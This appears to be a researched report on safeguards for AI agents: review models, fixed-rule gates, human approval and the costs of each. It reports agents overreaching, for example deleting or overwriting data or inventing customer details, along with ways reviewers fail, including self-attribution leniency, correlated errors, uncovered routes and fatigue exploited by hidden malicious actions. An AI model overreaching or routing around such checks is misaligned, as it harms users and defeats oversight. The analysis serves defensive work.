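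Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real tool calls from its staff. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, adding the slower check raised the share wrongly allowed from 6.6% to 17%. The true rate may be higher, because these cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a model may also find harder to detect.

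In most of the false clearances Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

### How much a second judge adds

Suppose one judge errs with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one judge's error tells you nothing about whether the other has erred. If *r* is 1, they always err together, which is possible only when *p* and *q* are equal. The chance that both err on the same action is

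*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The term *pq* is the chance that both judges err if their errors are unrelated. The rest comes from the definition of correlation, which takes the amount by which the actual chance of both erring exceeds *pq* and divides it by the product of the judges' standard deviations, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)). For two judges who each err 5% of the time, *pq* is 0.0025 and the product of the standard deviations is 0.0475.

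| Correlation between errors | Chance that both err |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.73%, or 1 in 138 |
| 0.5 | 2.6%, or 1 in 38 |
| 1 | 5%, or 1 in 20 |

If two judges each err 5% of the time, adding the second cuts mistakes by a factor of 20 when their errors are unrelated, but only roughly halves them, to about 2.6%, when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Two judges who each err 15% of the time would do better than that if their errors were unrelated, since both would be wrong only 2.25% of the time (0.15²).

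Radpour (2026) argues on these grounds in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an AI checker can be worth having even if it is not very accurate. In one example, a person spots 80% of a laboratory's hazards and a model spots 70%, so together they miss only 6%. This calculation multiplies the two error rates, which assumes that the errors are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair would miss about 15%, not far below the person's 20% alone. Radpour expects a low correlation because models do not get tired or develop tunnel vision. That is a good reason to pair a model with a person, but it doesn't apply to a pair of models.

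Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check of whether the reviewer's and testers' errors were independent. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. Both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed 9.5%, so the correlation between their errors was only about 0.09. Yet stopping a command whenever either objected would have caught just six more than the reviewer alone, because the testers refused so few.

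### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33%. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

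The *r* in the formula depends on how often two reviewers are wrong about the same action, because a gate's only possible mistake about a dangerous action is to allow it. Two models could usually choose the same wrong answer when both err, yet seldom err together. But this kind of agreement does suggest that their mistakes have common causes.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a measure closer to what a gate needs. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one of them was wrong. They then corrected for chance, allowing for each model's error rate and for questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, the average was about 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

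Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They ran the models' answers to open-ended prompts through a compression program, since texts with similar patterns compress better together than separately. The pairs whose writing was least similar by this measure scored 0.09 for shared errors, and the most similar pairs scored 0.17. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. An operator might one day choose a reviewer this way, but Tieman and Markou have not tested whether such pairs catch more mistakes.

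Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A gate that stopped an action whenever any model objected could catch errors the majority missed, but it would also stop correct actions whenever one of the 15 objected by mistake.

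### A model reviewing its own action

Asking the agent's own model to check an action is convenient, but models tend to be lenient about what they have just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes. The same action appeared either in a new conversation or as the model's own earlier work.

The models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change made by following planted malicious instructions if the change appeared to be its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably reduce this bias.

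Telling a model that it had written something had little effect on the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had actually just produced the action, and much weaker for actions by other models or people. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will check its own work.

Starting a new conversation for each review is an easy way to avoid much of this bias, but it gives the reviewer no information that the agent lacked. If a model has mistaken a live volume for a practice copy, another instance with the same evidence may well make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found a related problem: a model marking other models' answers scored less accurate models too highly, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This could affect auto mode. When Anthropic described the design,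 the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was checking others.

### Six agents in a simulated radiology department

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed rules and a model checker on the same agents. The agents read invented patient records and wrote one of three documents, such as a summary of an urgent finding and who had been told about it. Severe errors were those that could immediately affect a patient's care, for example recording a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

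Of the 48 cases, 43 also had a version with a plausible but misleading document, such as a letter from another hospital naming the wrong side. Six agents each attempted all 91 versions under three arrangements, making 1,638 attempts.

| Checks before each action that changed something | Attempts with a severe error |
|---|---|
| Standard permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
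| Permissions, rules and a model checker | 13.2% |

The drop with rules alone was small enough to be chance, but the drop with the rules and the model checker together was not. The checker prevented about a fifth of the severe errors that remained after the rules were applied.

With the rules and the checker both in place, 404 of 595 blocks (68%) were false, meaning they stopped correct actions. The rules alone did little better, with 125 false blocks out of 196 (64%). Half of those false blocks came from a single rule that rejected any claim about a task's status if nobody had written a check for it. The false blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks agents completed, because agents could revise a blocked action and try again.

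Correct blocks were also less effective because the agent could try again. The gate correctly blocked at least one action in 170 attempts, but 41 of those attempts still ended in a severe error. Sometimes the agent removed only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted content that was still misleading.

Eminovic and colleagues found no benefit from using a larger checker. For two of the agents, they replaced Gemma-4-31B, a small model, with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The larger model blocked about half as many actions (135 compared with 240), but about the same share of its blocks were sound, and severe errors did not fall. The test covered only two agents with one run each, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

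The most likely explanation is that the checker and the agent relied on the same documents. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the attempts that contained one, whether or not they went on to make a severe error. More than half of the false statements behind severe errors in these attempts cited it as their source. A checker that looks up the same document will find support for what the agent wrote. Likewise, even a more skilled second doctor cannot learn about a sedative by rereading a chart that omits it.

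### When the instruction is ambiguous

An unclear instruction can also mislead both the agent and the reviewer. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine work on computer systems. Each request made the user's goal clear but left some doubt about what the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. The paper's benchmark, AmPermBench, compared 253 resulting actions with an answer key.

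Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which the reviewer doesn't check. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the overreach and blocked 31.9% of the sound actions. Auto mode did worst on cleanup tasks, where it let through 92.9% of the overreach. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record a system's state instead, and the reviewer didn't check those edits.

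Ji and colleagues chose requests meant to be difficult, so 81% is not the rate in everyday use and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested the version available in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information. The gap in coverage still matters, because an agent can take a route the reviewer doesn't cover without trying to avoid the reviewer.

When an instruction is ambiguous, the reviewer could ask the user what they meant. Yan (2026) tried this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 44 of the participants who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A model had sorted the day's 18 actions in advance into those to allow and those to refer to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, as well as three that the task required, but participants then approved 46% of the overreaching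 ones.

### Fixed rules

A gate made of fixed rules, such as "no agent may delete a volume labelled production", requires no interpretation. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that only such a gate can guarantee that a forbidden action will not happen.

Their argument starts from the fact that a language model receives the user's instructions and the web pages or files it reads as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream proves where a passage came from, so an attacker can write a document that looks like an instruction. Training can make a model harder to fool, but it can't eliminate the risk. A reviewer model that reads the same text has the same weakness.

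Under one proposal, the agent chooses from a fixed list of action types and fills in the details. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks the proposed action against the rules and the user's identity. If the rules permit the action, another program carries it out. Persuasive text from the agent cannot change the result, but this guarantee holds only if the programmers have implemented the rules correctly and the agent has no other way to act.

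A fixed-rule check also covers only what its rules forbid. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a user who has permission to send email and can still send a harmful message. Railway's token check was also a fixed rule, and the PocketOS agent passed it. In the radiology study, the rules could confirm that a cited report existed and was current, but not that another hospital's letter named the correct side of the body.

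Fixed rules can be precise when they cover something simple. *Parallax (2026)* describes a gate whose rules blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. When the developers switched on a trained classifier for every type of action, the gate blocked 18 of the 50, and the classifier caused 14 of these false blocks. It had learned from examples of malicious text, not from agents' actions, and it labelled ordinary file changes and emails as attacks with complete confidence.

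A rule can still give the wrong result if its information is wrong. *Agent-First Tool API (2026)* reports on a business system that automatically treats an action as riskier if it touches another brand's records. Over four weeks and 1,247 actions, the system escalated 23 unnecessarily. In one case, a headquarters manager was allowed to view other brands' records, but nobody had added this permission to the new role's settings. A rule protecting volumes labelled "production" would likewise fail to protect a production volume that someone forgot to label.

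Some systems use a model to assign the labels, so the rules are only as accurate as its labels. Yan tested this by having a model sort tools into categories such as "delete" and "spend" and simulating a rule that banned one category at a time. The rule failed to block 14% of the tools in the banned category. Of ten tools chosen because they were hard to classify, five received different action labels when the model labeled them again.

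*Atomic Decision Boundaries (2026)* points out that a rule can also fail if the system checks an action in one step and performs it in another, because the situation may change in between. For example, a gate might confirm that a volume is empty and allow its deletion, but another program might save data there before the deletion happens. To prevent this, the system has to check and act in a single step that nothing can interrupt. This is difficult if a person has to approve the action, because that may take hours.

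Rules and models therefore suit different jobs. A rule can reliably stop an agent from deleting the live database if someone thought to write the rule and the database is labeled correctly. A model can detect that deleting a volume is unrelated to fixing a login, a case nobody would have written a rule for. A gate can use both, with the model able to block additional actions but not to approve any that the rules forbid.

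### Separating the reviewer from the agent

The law bars surgeons with a patient waiting for a donor's kidney from declaring that donor's death. An AI reviewer has no such patient, but the people who configure it may want the agent's task finished.

Anthropic writes most of the instructions for auto mode's reviewer. Customers can change which systems the reviewer treats as theirs, what it blocks and which exceptions it allows. A security team can use these settings to tighten the rules, but a developer with a deadline could loosen them. Auto mode prevents some of this by setting aside any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run any code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook (2026)* adds that the program never takes its starting mode from a project's own settings files. This is sensible because those files may have come from a stranger and an agent may be able to edit them.

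The evidence a reviewer sees affects its independence as much as its instructions do. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. If an agent mistakes a volume for a practice copy, it therefore can't persuade the reviewer to make the same mistake. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the reviewer got worse at recognising overreach.

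But a reviewer with so little information can't tell whether a volume number refers to the live database. Anthropic has since begun to supply some facts directly, such as whether a folder contains unsaved changes that a command would discard. Before a deletion, the most useful facts would come from the hosting company's records, which could show what is using the volume and when anyone last made a separate backup. Checking them, like doing a blood-flow scan, doesn't depend on the first judge's account.

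If developers rewarded a reviewer partly for how many tasks the agent completed, it would learn to allow doubtful actions, because a block by itself never completes a task. Product decisions can also make a reviewer more permissive. Anthropic added the slower check, which made false blocks rare but more than doubled the rate of false clearances. That may be right for everyday coding, where many users would switch off a reviewer that wrongly stopped one action in twelve. But the quick check alone would be better for deleting a database, because it wrongly clears fewer actions.

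A company that sells both the agent and the reviewer also has an interest in the reviewer scoring well. Anthropic reports that an outside firm it commissioned made 720 attempts to hijack its newest models in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. The programmer Willison (2026) would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. The test also showed little about the reviewer, because only about one in 1,100 attempts succeeded against these models without it. Apollo Research, a safety firm, ran a more informative test, for which it wrote its own attacks and kept some of them secret from Anthropic. The reviewer's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

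Separation also fails if the person who wants the task done can overrule the reviewer. A Claude Code user can leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut, although a company's administrators can set the default for everyone. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. This lets tasks continue after false blocks, but an agent that keeps trying will eventually have its requests sent to the user, and users approve 97% of requests. When no user is present, the program stops instead, which is safer.

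For irreversible actions, an organisation could let the user appeal against a block but require someone outside the project to lift it. *R-BED (2026)*, a framework for evaluating AI systems, similarly bars the team that fixes a serious failure from verifying the fix. A company as small as PocketOS may have nobody outside the project to ask. Its hosting company could decide whether to lift the block instead, since it has little to gain from a customer's deletion going ahead right away.

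## What do the safeguards cost in speed, and when is the cost worth paying?

A safeguard delays or blocks many sound actions to catch a few bad ones. It also takes up reviewers' attention and leaves some tasks unfinished. Hospitals face similar problems. In New York, brain death examinations were an average of 19.2 hours apart, and this gap was associated with cardiac arrests and fewer families consenting to organ donation.

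### Waiting

Automated checks add little delay. In *ChannelGuard* (2026), a simple gate took about 5 milliseconds, and each call to a model that checked other models' work took about 2.4 seconds. Checks can also be cheap. The model reviewer in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) cost $72 per million requests.

People take much longer to respond. In the code review study by Yu and colleagues, the median response time reached 13.5 hours. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for approving robots' actions, suggests that most of the delay may come from supervisors' response time rather than computing, but offers no measurements.

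Replacing people with an automated reviewer removes most of the waiting. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what the agent can reach. Without the automated reviewer, each of the other 720 would have stopped for a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user a question.

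The effect on output is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. But keen users may have adopted it first, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful work.

A wait also wastes less time if the agent has something else to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that rely on one person to answer their questions, with separate penalties for delay, interrupting the person and time spent answering. An agent with other work can benefit from asking early, because the person may answer while it works. In 864 simulated cases, coordinating the agents' questions led to penalties 18–31% lower on average than under three standard rules for when to ask.

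### Attention

Yan's experiment measured attention directly. Its 113 participants supervised 11 actions that the task required and seven that went beyond it. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second decided only on the ten that a model referred to them, and a third wrote four standing rules in advance.

| Method | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Total time per person |
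|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Nearly all the required actions went ahead under every method. People who approved each action let through 94.1% of the required ones, compared with 96.9% under automated review. The difference in overreach between those two methods could easily be due to chance in groups this small. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the only reliable difference in overreach was between user-written rules and approving every action.

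The rules did not reliably save time either, but one day may be too short a test. Participants spent about 98 of their 129 seconds answering requests, leaving about 31 for writing the rules. Once written, the rules would save about 45 seconds each time the same day was repeated, but they would also keep letting more overreach through.

At $80 an hour, 142 seconds of a person's time costs about $3.20. Approval fatigue and interruptions to other work probably matter more.

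Operators can reduce the demands on users' attention by limiting how many questions an agent may ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models doing customer service for simulated users. Each question counted as one unit of attention, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for not being worth asking. Limits of one to three questions cut the attention used by 36–73%, while agents kept 86–94% of the task score they had earned without a limit. The limits did not apply to mandatory confirmations, so an operator could restrict other questions and still require approval for every deletion.

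### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

A false block does little harm if the agent can simply try another way, but it does far more if it ends a job that was supposed to run overnight. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied how having a model check each action affects whole tasks in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran 2,970 simulated customer service conversations for an airline and a shop, using two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

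The agent acted directly in the simplest setup. In the most heavily checked one, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and checked it against the company's rules. The agent could revise an action that failed the check, but after three rejections in one turn the last proposal went ahead anyway.

The table shows the share of airline tasks completed within a given number of turns. A turn is one exchange with the customer or the company's software.

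| Turns | GPT-OSS-20B, unchecked | GPT-OSS-20B, checked | GLM-4-9B, unchecked | GLM-4-9B, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.0% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 22.7% | 20.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| End of run | 22.7% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 25.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B was slower with checking at first but caught up. GLM-4-9B finished slightly lower with checking, though the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Checking also made little difference on the shop tasks.

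Safety hardly improved. The share of airline tasks completed without breaking any rule stayed at zero for GPT-OSS-20B and rose from 0.7% to 4.7% for GLM-4-9B. In a separate test on shop tasks, Sah and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's conversation limit in steps from 10 turns to 80. Completion rose from 3.2% at 15 turns to 5.2% at 30 and then stopped rising, while safe completion stayed near zero. This test gave the agent more turns on the same tasks, so it does not show how checking works on longer tasks.

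The checker reportedly intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that almost no tasks were completed safely. Most violations in the shop tasks involved invented details, such as a made-up name and postcode that the agent used to get into a customer's account. The 94% figure is very unlikely to include these violations, because there were far too few rejections in the whole study.

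With the safeguards, the models processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. This increase is called the "verifier tax", but some of it came from the added planning step rather than the checking.

The study also reports that agents seldom recovered after a block, but these agents failed most tasks even without one. They completed 21.3% of the tasks that ran without any rejection or software error, and 18.7% of those with a rejection but no software error, so a block by itself made little difference. Stronger agents have more successes to lose, but they also seem better at finding another way to complete a task. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials.

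### A rule for deciding

A gate is worth having if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* × *T* + *f* × *B*

The values below are illustrative, for a gate that holds an action until a person approves it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the action is a mistake | 0.5% |
| *d* | Share of mistakes the gate catches | 60% |
| *L* | Loss if the mistake goes through | Varies |
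| *c* | Cost of an hour's delay | $80 |
| *T* | Hours waited | 0.25 |
| *f* | Chance that the gate blocks a sound action | 5% |
| *B* | Cost of a false block | $50 |

The wait costs $80 × 0.25 = $20, and false blocks add an average of 5% × $50 = $2.50, so the gate costs $22.50 per action. It prevents 0.005 × 0.6 = 0.3% of the possible loss, so it breaks even when the possible loss is $22.50 / 0.003 = $7,500.

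The gate costs $22.50 to use and prevents an average loss of $600 for a database worth $200,000. For a scratch file worth $500, it prevents an average loss of only $1.50, so the agent should delete the file without using the gate.

The loss is what the owner would actually suffer, which can be less than the data is worth. If the owner of the $200,000 database could restore it from a tested backup for $2,000, the gate prevents an average loss of $6 and is no longer worth its cost.

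The rule also supports gating few actions. Only 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible, according to Anthropic figures cited by the software company Cosmic. At $22.50 each, gating 10,000 actions would cost $225,000, while gating only the 80 that this rate implies are irreversible would cost $1,800.

An automated reviewer is worth using at much lower stakes. If a review takes five seconds, it costs about 11 cents at $80 an hour. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode caught 83% of real overreach and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If each false block costs $1 for a retry, the reviewer breaks even when an overreaching action would cause a loss of about $28.

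With that reviewer in place, the chance that a mistake reaches the person approving the action falls from 0.5% to about 0.085%, so the break-even loss for the person's approval rises from $7,500 to about $44,000. The $44,000 figure assumes that the person catches the mistakes the reviewer missed as reliably as any others, which may be too generous. Even so, the person's approval would be worth its cost for the $200,000 database.

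An organisation that makes thousands of such decisions and could survive any single loss can rely on averages. A small company that could go bankrupt over one deletion has reason to be more cautious. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that allows an action only if the expected loss is low enough and the chance of a loss above a set size is under a limit.

### What a delay can teach

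*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines a similar choice about developing natural land. Building on a valley cannot be undone, but waiting leaves the option to build later. If information about the consequences may arrive in the meantime, keeping that option open has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument with two periods. Development earns a known profit in the first period and turns out either beneficial or harmful in the second. A developer who waits learns which it is and builds only if it is beneficial. Waiting is better if the chance of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the first period's profit.

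That is the rule for gates when *d* is 100% and there are no false blocks, because waiting always reveals a mistake and loses only the profit from acting sooner. At real gates, waiting reveals less. If it reveals nothing, *d* is zero and the wait delays the action without any benefit, however large the possible loss. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists a chance to learn as a necessary condition for this kind of value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

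The information must also be able to change the decision. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) proves that information has no value if the same action is best whatever it shows. For example, checking whether a scratch file is still in use is worthless if the owner would delete the file either way.

Fisher and Hanemann point out that somebody usually has to spend money or effort to get information. UniSuper's private cloud was deleted after a year's wait, but nobody investigated during that year. The money or effort spent investigating also belongs on the right-hand side of the rule.

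Sometimes the only way to get the information is to act, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, though perhaps only a few test wells. An agent can often get the information from a reversible step, such as a scream test, which means switching a system off to see whether anyone complains.

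They also defend Arrow and Fisher by arguing that an irreversible action is sometimes right, because developing now is still the better choice if the immediate profit is large enough.

### When other people bear the loss

An operator that counts only its own losses will use too few gates. Suppose a mistaken deletion would cost the operator $5,000 and its customers $50,000. With the same illustrative figures, the gate prevents an average loss of $15 to the operator, less than its $22.50 cost. When customers' losses are included, the gate prevents an average loss of $165.

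Making operators pay for the harm they cause would align the two calculations, but only if the victims can find out what happened and prove it. Philadelphia police, for example, did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. The company that receives the agent's request can instead impose the safeguard on everyone, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

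Delay can also harm outsiders. Patients waiting for a transplant bear much of the harm when a declaration of death takes longer, and customers whose card details have leaked need a quick warning. An operator that left the harm to these people out of *c* would make the wait too long.

### When nobody knows how often the agent is wrong

Operators seldom know *p*, but they may not need an exact figure. For the $200,000 database, the gate is worth its cost if *p* is above $22.50 ÷ (0.6 × $200,000), or about one mistake in 5,300 actions. For the $500 file, *p* would have to be above 7.5%. So whether the agent errs once in a hundred deletions or once in a thousand, the operator should gate the database and not the file.

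A clean record is weak evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary. By the rule of three, an agent that has made 1,000 deletions without a mistake could still have an error rate as high as 0.3%. It would need about 16,000 deletions without a mistake to show that its error rate is probably below one in 5,300, and that estimate would hold only if future deletions resembled the past ones.

The error rate also depends on which actions the operator counts. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer checked 720 and denied seven. That is 0.07% of all the actions but about 1% of those reviewed. Denials are only a rough guide to mistakes, since a reviewer may stop sound actions and miss bad ones. But the difference between the two rates shows why an error rate averaged over all of an agent's actions can be much too low for the dangerous ones.

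A new model can change *p* too. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies a similar calculation to a robot diagnosing its own failures. Under the paper's illustrative costs, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask for help, because the expected cost is 7.0 for acting alone and 5.4 for asking. At 80% accuracy, it should act alone, because the expected cost is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking.

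### When more requests make reviewers worse

So far, *d* has been fixed. But if approval fatigue sets in, each extra request also weakens the protection for all the others.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. A model scored each action for risk, and every action that scored above a chosen threshold went to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set capacity, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer would reach that minimum at the 65th request.

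| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the system sends less than the safest share of actions for review, it allows too many dangerous ones without review, and if it sends more, the tired reviewer approves too many of them. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption about fatigue and is not a finding about real people.

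The 64–72% range should not guide a real system, because Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous or in need of approval, a far higher proportion than in ordinary work. Where dangerous actions are rare, the safest share is probably much lower.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the gate sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the gate sent only 26%, the reviewer stayed alert until about 100 harmless actions had occurred.

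Anthropic's testers had a catch rate that fell from about 17% to 5% over a long session, which gives some real values for *d*. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even loss for a person's approval is about $26,000 when *d* is 17% and $90,000 when it is 5%.

Suppose a reviewer sees 20 requests a day, each for a database worth $200,000, and catches 17% of mistakes. If 0.5% of requests are mistakes, the reviews prevent an average of $3,400 in losses a day. The company then adds 100 requests a day about $500 files, and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 5% for both kinds of request. The database reviews now prevent only $1,000 a day, and the file reviews add $12.50.
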